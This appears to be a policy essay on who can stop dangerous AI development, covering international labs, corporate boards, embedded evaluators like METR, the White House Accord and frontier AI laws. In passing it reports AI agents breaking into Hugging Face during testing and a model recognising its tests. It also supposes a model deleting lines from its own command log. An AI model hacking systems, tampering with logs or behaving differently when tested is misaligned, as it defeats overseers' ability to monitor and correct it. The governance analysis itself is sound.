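One of Bostrom's suggestions would give foreign governments more power than a shareholder's vote. To discourage the United States from seizing the company, a group of countries could hold cryptographic keys, and the company's data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent signed messages. The same method could be used to stop dangerous work. If nine countries held keys and any six could halt the work, a dangerous step would go ahead only if at least four of them misjudged it. If each country had a 5% chance of misjudging it, independently of the others, the chance of that would be about 0.06%. It would be higher if governments voted for their own advantage or all relied on the company's account of the risk.

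### One international laboratory

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a single international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, partly to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The proposal draws heavily on Intelsat, an organisation of governments that built a global satellite network. According to Bostrom, Intelsat's members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the network and their use of it, with extra rules to protect smaller members. If governments with different interests had to agree on dangerous steps, one country's mistake or change of regime would be less likely to decide the outcome.

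Bostrom doubts that such a project would be fast enough to compete, or that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world. It also would not stop other projects by itself, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from setting up a rival, Intersputnik. Without a binding ban on competitors, an international laboratory would be a sixth developer, and the chance that one of them wrongly went ahead would rise from 23% to 26%. With a ban, it would be a single point of failure, though one that several governments could watch.

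Bengio wants to avoid both problems. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that no single person, corporation or government should be able to abuse the power of AGI. His 2023 essay proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments, to develop AI that can defend people against dangerous AI. The laboratories would share their findings with each other but not with the public. If one laboratory's system escaped control, the others would have systems at least as capable to use against it.

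He rejects companies for this work because investors would push them to expand and to keep important discoveries to themselves. He also rejects control by one government because it might use the technology against other countries or its own opponents.

The network of laboratories would protect better against an escaped AI system than against an engineered pandemic, because rival laboratories could fight a pandemic but not undo it. Having several laboratories would also create more chances for one of them to make a grave mistake alone. Bengio wants an umbrella organisation to set safety standards for them all. If it also had to approve the most dangerous steps, no laboratory could take one alone, but the organisation would need to run its own tests to catch problems the laboratories had missed.

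## Boards, auditors and evaluators inside the companies

No umbrella organisation for AI laboratories exists yet, but companies already have people who are supposed to check their managers' decisions. These include directors, safety committees and, since autumn 2026, outside evaluators with desks in a developer's offices. Their value depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes as the people they check.

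### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a developer's safety team misses 10% of the dangerous faults in its models, and an outside reviewer also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the errors are correlated, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each reviewer's chance of a miss and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. When ρ = 0.5, the chance is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The outsider then catches only 45% of the faults the team missed, instead of 90%.

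Suppose the correlation arises because the reviewers all rely on one shared test half the time, reaching the same verdict, and judge independently the rest of the time. Five of them together would still miss 5% of faults. Adding a less skilled reviewer who misses 30% of faults, but independently of the team, would reduce that to 1.5%.

Reviewers need access and influence as well as independence. If the independent reviewer who misses 10% can't read half of the relevant records, she can't find the faults that appear only there, and the share of faults that get through rises from 1% to 5.5%, the same as when the errors were correlated. The share is also 5.5% if managers ignore half of her warnings, or if half of them arrive after the release.

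An effective check therefore requires a reviewer who is independent, informed, consulted before the decision and able to stop it. All four conditions must hold at once. If each holds half the time, independently of the others, the reviewer stops about 6% of the faults that the team missed, and 9.4% of all faults get through.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar list from studying older institutions such as banks and courts. It adds that the person in control must have "something to lose" by failing to act. Someone could meet all four conditions and still keep quiet because silence is easier.

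### Who can overrule the chief executive

A company's directors can normally dismiss its chief executive, so their independence depends on who chooses them.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The directors, or the foundation by replacing them |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority | The directors |
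| Google | Shareholders in its parent, Alphabet; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half the votes in 2025 | Alphabet's directors, and ultimately the founders |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had about 60% of the votes in 2025 | Nobody, if he resists |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Its owner, SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | Nobody, if he resists |

OpenAI adopted its structure in October 2025, when it turned its business into a company that can pay ordinary shareholders. The foundation received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. But almost all the foundation's directors, including Altman, then also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

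Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company, so they don't profit if it hurries. But under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trustees also have to learn about a model's dangers mainly from people who work for the chief executive, so they will tend to miss whatever those people miss.

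Zuckerberg and Musk can replace directors who oppose them, so their boards may persuade them but cannot stop them. Google is slightly different because Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, has superiors who could stop him, but they have as much reason as he does to want Google to win.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with them. A non-profit board then controlled the whole organisation and had no duty to maximise investors' profits, so the directors were within their formal powers.

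The directors who fired Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive could not keep him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

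The directors had weakened their position by giving almost no explanation. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. A board with clear evidence about a dangerous model might have kept more of them on its side. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore good evidence that a board can fail to remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence that the board could not have held back a release.

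The directors also lacked information that even a board with complete practical control would need to stop a launch. Helen Toner, one of the four, has said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

### Safety committees and worried staff

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release until the company has dealt with a safety concern. Altman was a member when the company created it in 2024, but he left within months. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became its chair. The power to delay a release is easier to use than the power to dismiss the company's leader, because employees are less likely to revolt over a late product. But reviewing launches would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents were still in testing.

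Outsiders have few ways to judge whether such a committee works. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies name the person who can stop a system, give the date that power began, and report whether anyone has used or tested it. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because many stops could mean either vigilant reviewers or careless engineers. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after somebody objected.

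Ordinary employees are often the best-informed reviewers and the first to see a problem. They are rarely independent, because their pay and promotion depend on the company's goodwill. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the terms. In an open letter the next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts. Such a channel would help even where the law protects whistleblowers, because an employee may not know whether a concern is serious enough to justify risking their career.

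Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company record each important decision before acting on it, along with the name of the person responsible and any objections. The public would see a summary, and an outside supervisor would see the full record, including who had objected. Managers could still override a warning, but only under their own names. Under this rule, the OpenAI staff who let the cybersecurity test continue on 27 June would at least have had to write down their reasons.

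They also admire the custom of asking every team before a rocket launch and holding the launch if any team says "no-go". The *Challenger* disaster is a reason for caution about this custom, since managers overruled the engineers who said no.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's. They were to verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. This was the first step in his plan for slowing AI progress. Altman pledged similar access at OpenAI.

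Within a week, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. Faculty would test models and their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work too. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents in July.

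Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Anthropic says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. The METR team is also barred from sharing what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

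Anthropic plans three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can publicly dispute |
| Third (METR) | Employee-like | Similar to the second level |

These terms followed an argument over what reviewers could publish. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over this because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" when it announced the Accenture deal in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In October, Anthropic said every partnership except METR's was at an early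 stage, with more limited access.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called the commitment excellent but judged in November that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company. He thinks that even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and annoying. His complaint describes the terms fairly, since an employee who designs models can see their architecture and METR's staff normally can't. Evaluators probably don't need the architecture to find out whether managers read a test report, but they might need it to judge whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

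Six people may also be too few to use the access they have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR managed the reading at OpenAI in the summer by giving most of it to one of OpenAI's own models. A reviewer who does that may save months but lose some independence, because the model may overlook the same faults in related models that it overlooked in itself.

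### What METR could publish

METR had investigated Anthropic before its embedded team arrived, and the results give an idea of what happens when a reviewer disagrees with a company. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, it studied internal data and interviewed staff to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI probably accounted for most of it.

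Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic allowed them to list the important evidence they could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious reason, since the danger under discussion was speed, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. Only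 someone who has seen the evidence can tell which motive explains more of the redactions, and METR is one of the few outsiders who have seen it.

METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated how much development was accelerating.

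METR, an outsider with good access, therefore noticed something that readers of Anthropic's own report would have missed, and told the public in the month when the company planned to sell its shares. This is strong evidence that METR was willing to embarrass Anthropic. But it published its view of the July models far too late, on 5 November, nearly four months afterwards and long after any decision about using them for research.

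Some disagreements can't be settled even with full access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns against talking about "auditing" AI safety as though accepted standards existed. She explains that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that kind of test. AI evaluators often have to use their judgement because they lack agreed rules like the ones financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can dispute the judgement and standards can develop.

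Her argument is also about correlated errors. If the developer and the evaluator depend on the same immature tests, having different employers does little to make their errors independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control oversight. Microsoft has a commercial interest in who controls oversight, but his concern is reasonable, because METR has assessed models for several leading companies and a blind spot in its methods could affect all of them.

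### Who pays the evaluators

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, accuses Amodei of choosing evaluators with ties to him and his company.

One claim is that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei. The funding is harder to establish than these connections. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, but this doesn't show that it was paying METR in 2026. METR states on its website that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. That statement rules out fees from Anthropic but doesn't identify METR's donors.

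The American Conservative also claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times reports instead that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort, so The American Conservative seems to have mistaken a planned investment for a fee. It is right about the underlying problem, because Anthropic does fund Accenture's work directly and says the money should eventually come from governments or a pool.

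Even a payment of $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the firm could afford to lose the contract, though the people who run it might be less willing to. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a frightening report about a popular model could hurt that business.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence on the day of the Accenture announcement. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. METR appears to meet the conditions. Whether Accenture does depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic. The conditions don't cover ties through donors or relatives, which METR's critics object to.

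METR probably depends on Anthropic most for access. It exists to study frontier models and can do little if developers shut it out. After the Hugging Face inquiry, its investigators admitted that a fear of discouraging other companies had affected some of their wording. Donations from a neutral foundation would not remove that fear. A contract that the company couldn't cancel after an unwelcome report would do more, as would a rule that someone other than the company chooses the evaluator. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators.

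### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six company leaders signed in September 2026, extends some of these arrangements to the wider industry. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that they promised:

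- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as use, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that ensures the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

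The accord has no penalties, and the signatories accept only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, though they will meet to develop standards.

Covering training as well as release is better than having a committee that reviews only launches, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during training and tests. But under these four promises, an auditor who finds that every monitor works does not have to ask whether the company should be training such a model at all. The promises also leave open who pays the auditor, how much the auditor may see, and whether the company must wait for the result.

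The board committee could make up for some of this if its members were willing to stop a project. It is easier to imagine directors doing this at OpenAI or Anthropic than at Meta or xAI, where the man who signed the accord can also replace the directors meant to enforce it.

### The missing power to stop

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Large banks know more about their own risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside them. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that embedded evaluators lack bank supervisors' secure funding and enforcement powers. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, because the money comes from the state or a compulsory levy. The supervisor can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally to actions such as freezing a product or blocking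 a dividend. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on it.

| Arrangement | Independent | Informed | Able to stop the decision | Consulted in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Partly; its members are directors | Partly; it relies on staff | Yes, for releases | For releases, but not necessarily for training |
| Anthropic's trust | Largely; trustees own no shares | Partly; it relies on the company | Only through the directors | Rarely; changing directors is slow |
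| Boards of Meta and xAI | No | Partly | Not against the chief executive | Depends on the chief executive |
| Employees | No | Yes, about their own work | Seldom | Often |
| METR at Anthropic | Largely, but it needs access | Largely | No | Possibly, but nobody has to wait for it |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Weakly; Anthropic pays | Partly | No | Possibly, but nobody has to wait for it |
| Outside auditor under the accord | Depends on the company's choice | Depends on the company | No | No requirement |

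OpenAI's pledge isn't in the table because a promise of access can't be graded without its terms.

A reviewer without a veto can still influence managers, who may change a plan to avoid bad publicity that could frighten customers and investors. But this pressure works slowly and only for findings that the public can understand, while a company may decide in an afternoon whether to give a training run internet access.

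Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies could give evaluators a real veto by contract, without waiting for a law. The evaluators' pay would come from a pooled fund that an independent body controls. They could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents operate outside an isolated test environment. Banking offers some encouragement, because before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their own clearing house examine members and expel those that failed, and legislation took over later.

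Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI evaluator would have even more reason to hesitate, because without accepted standards a company could always call a veto arbitrary. Agreeing in advance which tests a model must pass would make a veto easier to use.

The veto would also have to come before the company moved on to its next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two numbers for each new model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope the team had set beforehand. A growing gap between the two would be a sign of trouble, although neither number measures safety, since a long review can be a bad one. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and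 its evaluators review the models one at a time, taking six months for each. When they finish the third review, the company will already have finished its fifth model.

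## What the law requires of frontier developers

A developer that invites evaluators in, or signs the White House Accord, still decides how much power the evaluators have. Legislators can take that decision away by requiring the developer to disclose what it knows, requiring it to submit to an outside review, or letting an authority stop the developer. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The American laws rely on disclosure, and Illinois also requires an outside audit. Only the EU's law expressly lets an authority take a dangerous model off the market.

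### Four laws side by side

| Law | Applies fully to | Main duty | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Can an outsider block a release or a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, normally above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release: yes, but usually afterwards. Training: no express power |
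| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

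The EU AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, took effect in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will qualify, even if training has not finished. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to train or release a model, and the Act mostly does not cover purely internal use.

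SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

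The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine in California is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest developer the state can penalize. Under EU law, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, or 3% of that revenue.

Under SB 53, California can fine only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue must publish a short report on each frontier model and report incidents, but it faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. The law does not cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is a serious gap, since a smaller company could still publish dangerous weights.

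New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026), the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and can add reporting rules, but the bill doesn't give it a licensing authority's power to refuse a dangerous model.

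Illinois requires a similar statement from January 2027, and a framework and yearly audits from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can ban note-taking and copying. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. However, the auditor only verifies whether the company followed its own framework and made the required disclosures, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

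Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who should check AI models. Under the original SB 813, the state could approve private bodies to certify models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification was voluntary, so a developer could release a model without it and would face no deadline or fine. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. It regulated the auditors but gave them no power over releases.

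### Stronger powers that legislators dropped

American legislators have considered tougher rules, such as California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It would also have required yearly outside audits and set fines for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of compute, or up to $100 million for a training run with $1 billion of compute.

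SB 53 was milder than the bill it succeeded, and it was softened further before becoming law. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that required outside audits from 2030, which would have given the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. The California Legislature also lists a late cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

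New York came closest to creating a power to stop a release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

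Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, because nobody has settled which risks from AI are unreasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) suggests that agencies could settle this over time by turning the industry's best practices into binding standards. The group argues that without a rule against unreasonable risks, the public has no recourse against a company that publishes everything the law requires but fails to protect people.

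The amendments widened the range of harms the law covers. The threshold fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York dropped a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

### A danger sign a week before launch

Suppose these laws are unchanged in March 2028, and a large developer plans to release a hosted model worldwide on 14 March. On 7 March an engineer discovers that the model has twice deleted lines from the log of its own commands while doing routine coding for the company. The model may have been hiding something, or it may have been following an instruction to shorten long files. It would take a month to find out which.

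The company must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". Under all three state laws, an event that has hurt nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in doing so demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Honest lawyers could disagree about whether two deleted passages meet that test. New York's earlier text would have made the decision easier, because it also covered critical failures of a developer's technical controls that showed an increased risk.

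| Law | By the launch on 14 March | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess the risk and reduce it | The Commission may demand information, test the model, or restrict it |
| California SB 53 | Publish a summary of the risk assessments | Report by 22 March, if this is an incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish the summary; report by 10 March, if this is an incident | The state may pass the report to other authorities |
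| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | At the next yearly audit, show that it followed its framework |
| SB 813 as introduced | Nothing, unless it wants to keep a certificate | Cite the certificate if someone sues |
| AB 1405 | Nothing | Nothing |

The American laws in the table would delay the launch only if the company's own framework required a delay. If the company has promised in its framework to investigate any tampering with logs before a release, launching without an investigation would break all three state laws. But the company can change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could drop the promise on 10 March, launch on 14 March and announce the change on 9 April. A court might reject this, but the laws don't clearly forbid it.

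A company can also leave its strongest commitments out of the document it is legally bound to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he suspects that companies will submit one thing for the law and follow another "for real".

The EU could in principle stop the launch, but the Commission would have to learn about two deleted passages, obtain the records and form a judgement within a week. It would more likely act after release, which is soon enough if a hosted model turns out to be unreliable but too late if the weights have been published.

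The federal government might also intervene, although no federal statute covers frontier safety. TVW reports that developers voluntarily let American intelligence agencies screen models before release, and in 2026 the government used export controls to hold back finished models.

Disclosure can still give the managers a reason to postpone the launch, but only if they expect someone to check. They know that a report to New York, or a published summary that omits the deleted passages, could become evidence against them if something goes wrong. All three states prohibit material falsehoods about catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

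### Licences and safety cases

Under a licensing law, a developer would need permission for listed steps, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a model above a set level of ability. If the regulator had not answered, the developer could not go ahead. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to this in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying one without complying.

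A law could require developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Each developer would have to work out how to show this for its own model. British law has long required safety cases for nuclear plants. A legislature could let developers decide whether to release a model once they have submitted a safety case, or it could make the regulator's approval of the safety case a condition of a licence. Either rule would require the developer to show that the release is safe, reversing the burden placed on the *Challenger* engineers, who had to show that launching the shuttle was dangerous.

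A developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would not try. The deleted log lines weaken the second argument if the safeguards depend on the log. The developer would have to explain the deletions or show that a separate monitor would have caught them.

To judge such a case, a regulator would need the full test results, including the bad ones, and an account of who chose the tests and what they left out. It would also need records of outsiders' attempts to defeat the safeguards and of how fast staff respond to alarms. If the developer claimed that its model tampers with logs in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, it would need about 300,000 tests with no tampering to support the claim with 95% confidence, because a model that tampered at exactly that rate would still have a 5% chance of passing them all ((1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰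 ≈ 0.05). The tests would also have to resemble real work closely enough that the model could not recognise them, but GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its tests. The regulator would therefore want evidence about why the model deleted the lines as well as how often it does so.

A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors, and that those who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Mowshowitz worries similarly about the risk assessments and audits Amodei wants Congress to require. He doubts that anyone can write requirements for risk reports that a determined company could not game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

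### Regulators make mistakes too

Developers know far more about their models than any official does, and a regulator with the power to stop a launch can misuse that power by blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of a regulator being too lenient. After one of the planes crashed in October 2018, the agency's analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346. The agency had the information and the authority to ground the planes, but it had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

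The record on medicines comes closer to an error rate. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2017 that 32% of the 222 new drugs and biological treatments that American regulators approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a safety alert. Most of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since only three treatments were withdrawn and trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect. Treatments approved close to a legal deadline had more problems than others, which suggests that haste affects regulators' decisions too.

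A thorough review can take years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, spent about three and a half years on the technical review of a small reactor designed by the company NuScale. An AI model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

These examples weaken the case for licensing every model more than the case for licensing a few. Suppose developers plan 100 launches a year, one of which is dangerous in a way its developer has missed. A mediocre regulator stops 70% of the dangerous launches but also delays 20% of the safe ones. Over ten years it would stop about seven dangerous models, miss three, and delay nearly 200 safe ones. Those delays would be absurd if the danger were a rude chatbot, but worthwhile if it were a pandemic and the average delay were a month. A law could therefore require licences only for decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing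 the weights of a model with advanced biological skills.

A regulator can also avoid some difficult judgements by setting the stopping point in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. Nobody yet has an equally clear number for AI, but a rule against releasing a model while any tampering with logs remains unexplained would be workable.

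### Who benefits from heavy rules

Complying with rules costs a small company proportionately more. If a licence cost $50 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Established developers might welcome that. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

Their support does not prove that they captured the legislature. Both companies already publish frameworks and admit outside evaluators, so the law requires little more than they say they already do, and its revenue threshold exempts smaller firms from the audit. Open-source developers have more reason to object. When New York passed its original bill, IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quoted the AI Alliance Association, which argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use and that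 the rules would create "layers of busy work". A duty to prevent misuse would be hardest for open-source developers to meet. That burden is unfair when a model is harmless, but the rule is meant to impose it on models that could help someone make a pathogen.

Exempting small companies protects competition but leaves a gap in safety. A law could instead apply to developers based on what their models can do, and pay for small developers' tests from a fund. New York already has part of this arrangement, since large developers must share the cost of its new regulatory office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

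### Why not rely on lawsuits?

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to take precautions without an official telling them which ones to take. Courts also judge actual harm, so they don't have to predict it. The state laws leave existing liability in place, though those in New York and Illinois expressly create no new right for private citizens to sue.

Liability works well for harms a company can afford. But suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of helping an attacker start a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If the developer expects to earn $3 billion from the model, it will release the model. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could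 pay for such a pandemic. Victims might also struggle to prove which model had helped the attacker.

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. In 1957 it capped the industry's liability for an accident, and it relies on licensing and inspection to prevent one. Amodei, whose own company could be sued, wants both regulation and liability, and thinks complying with regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. The original SB 813 would have given certified developers some of that protection.

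### State laws and a federal one

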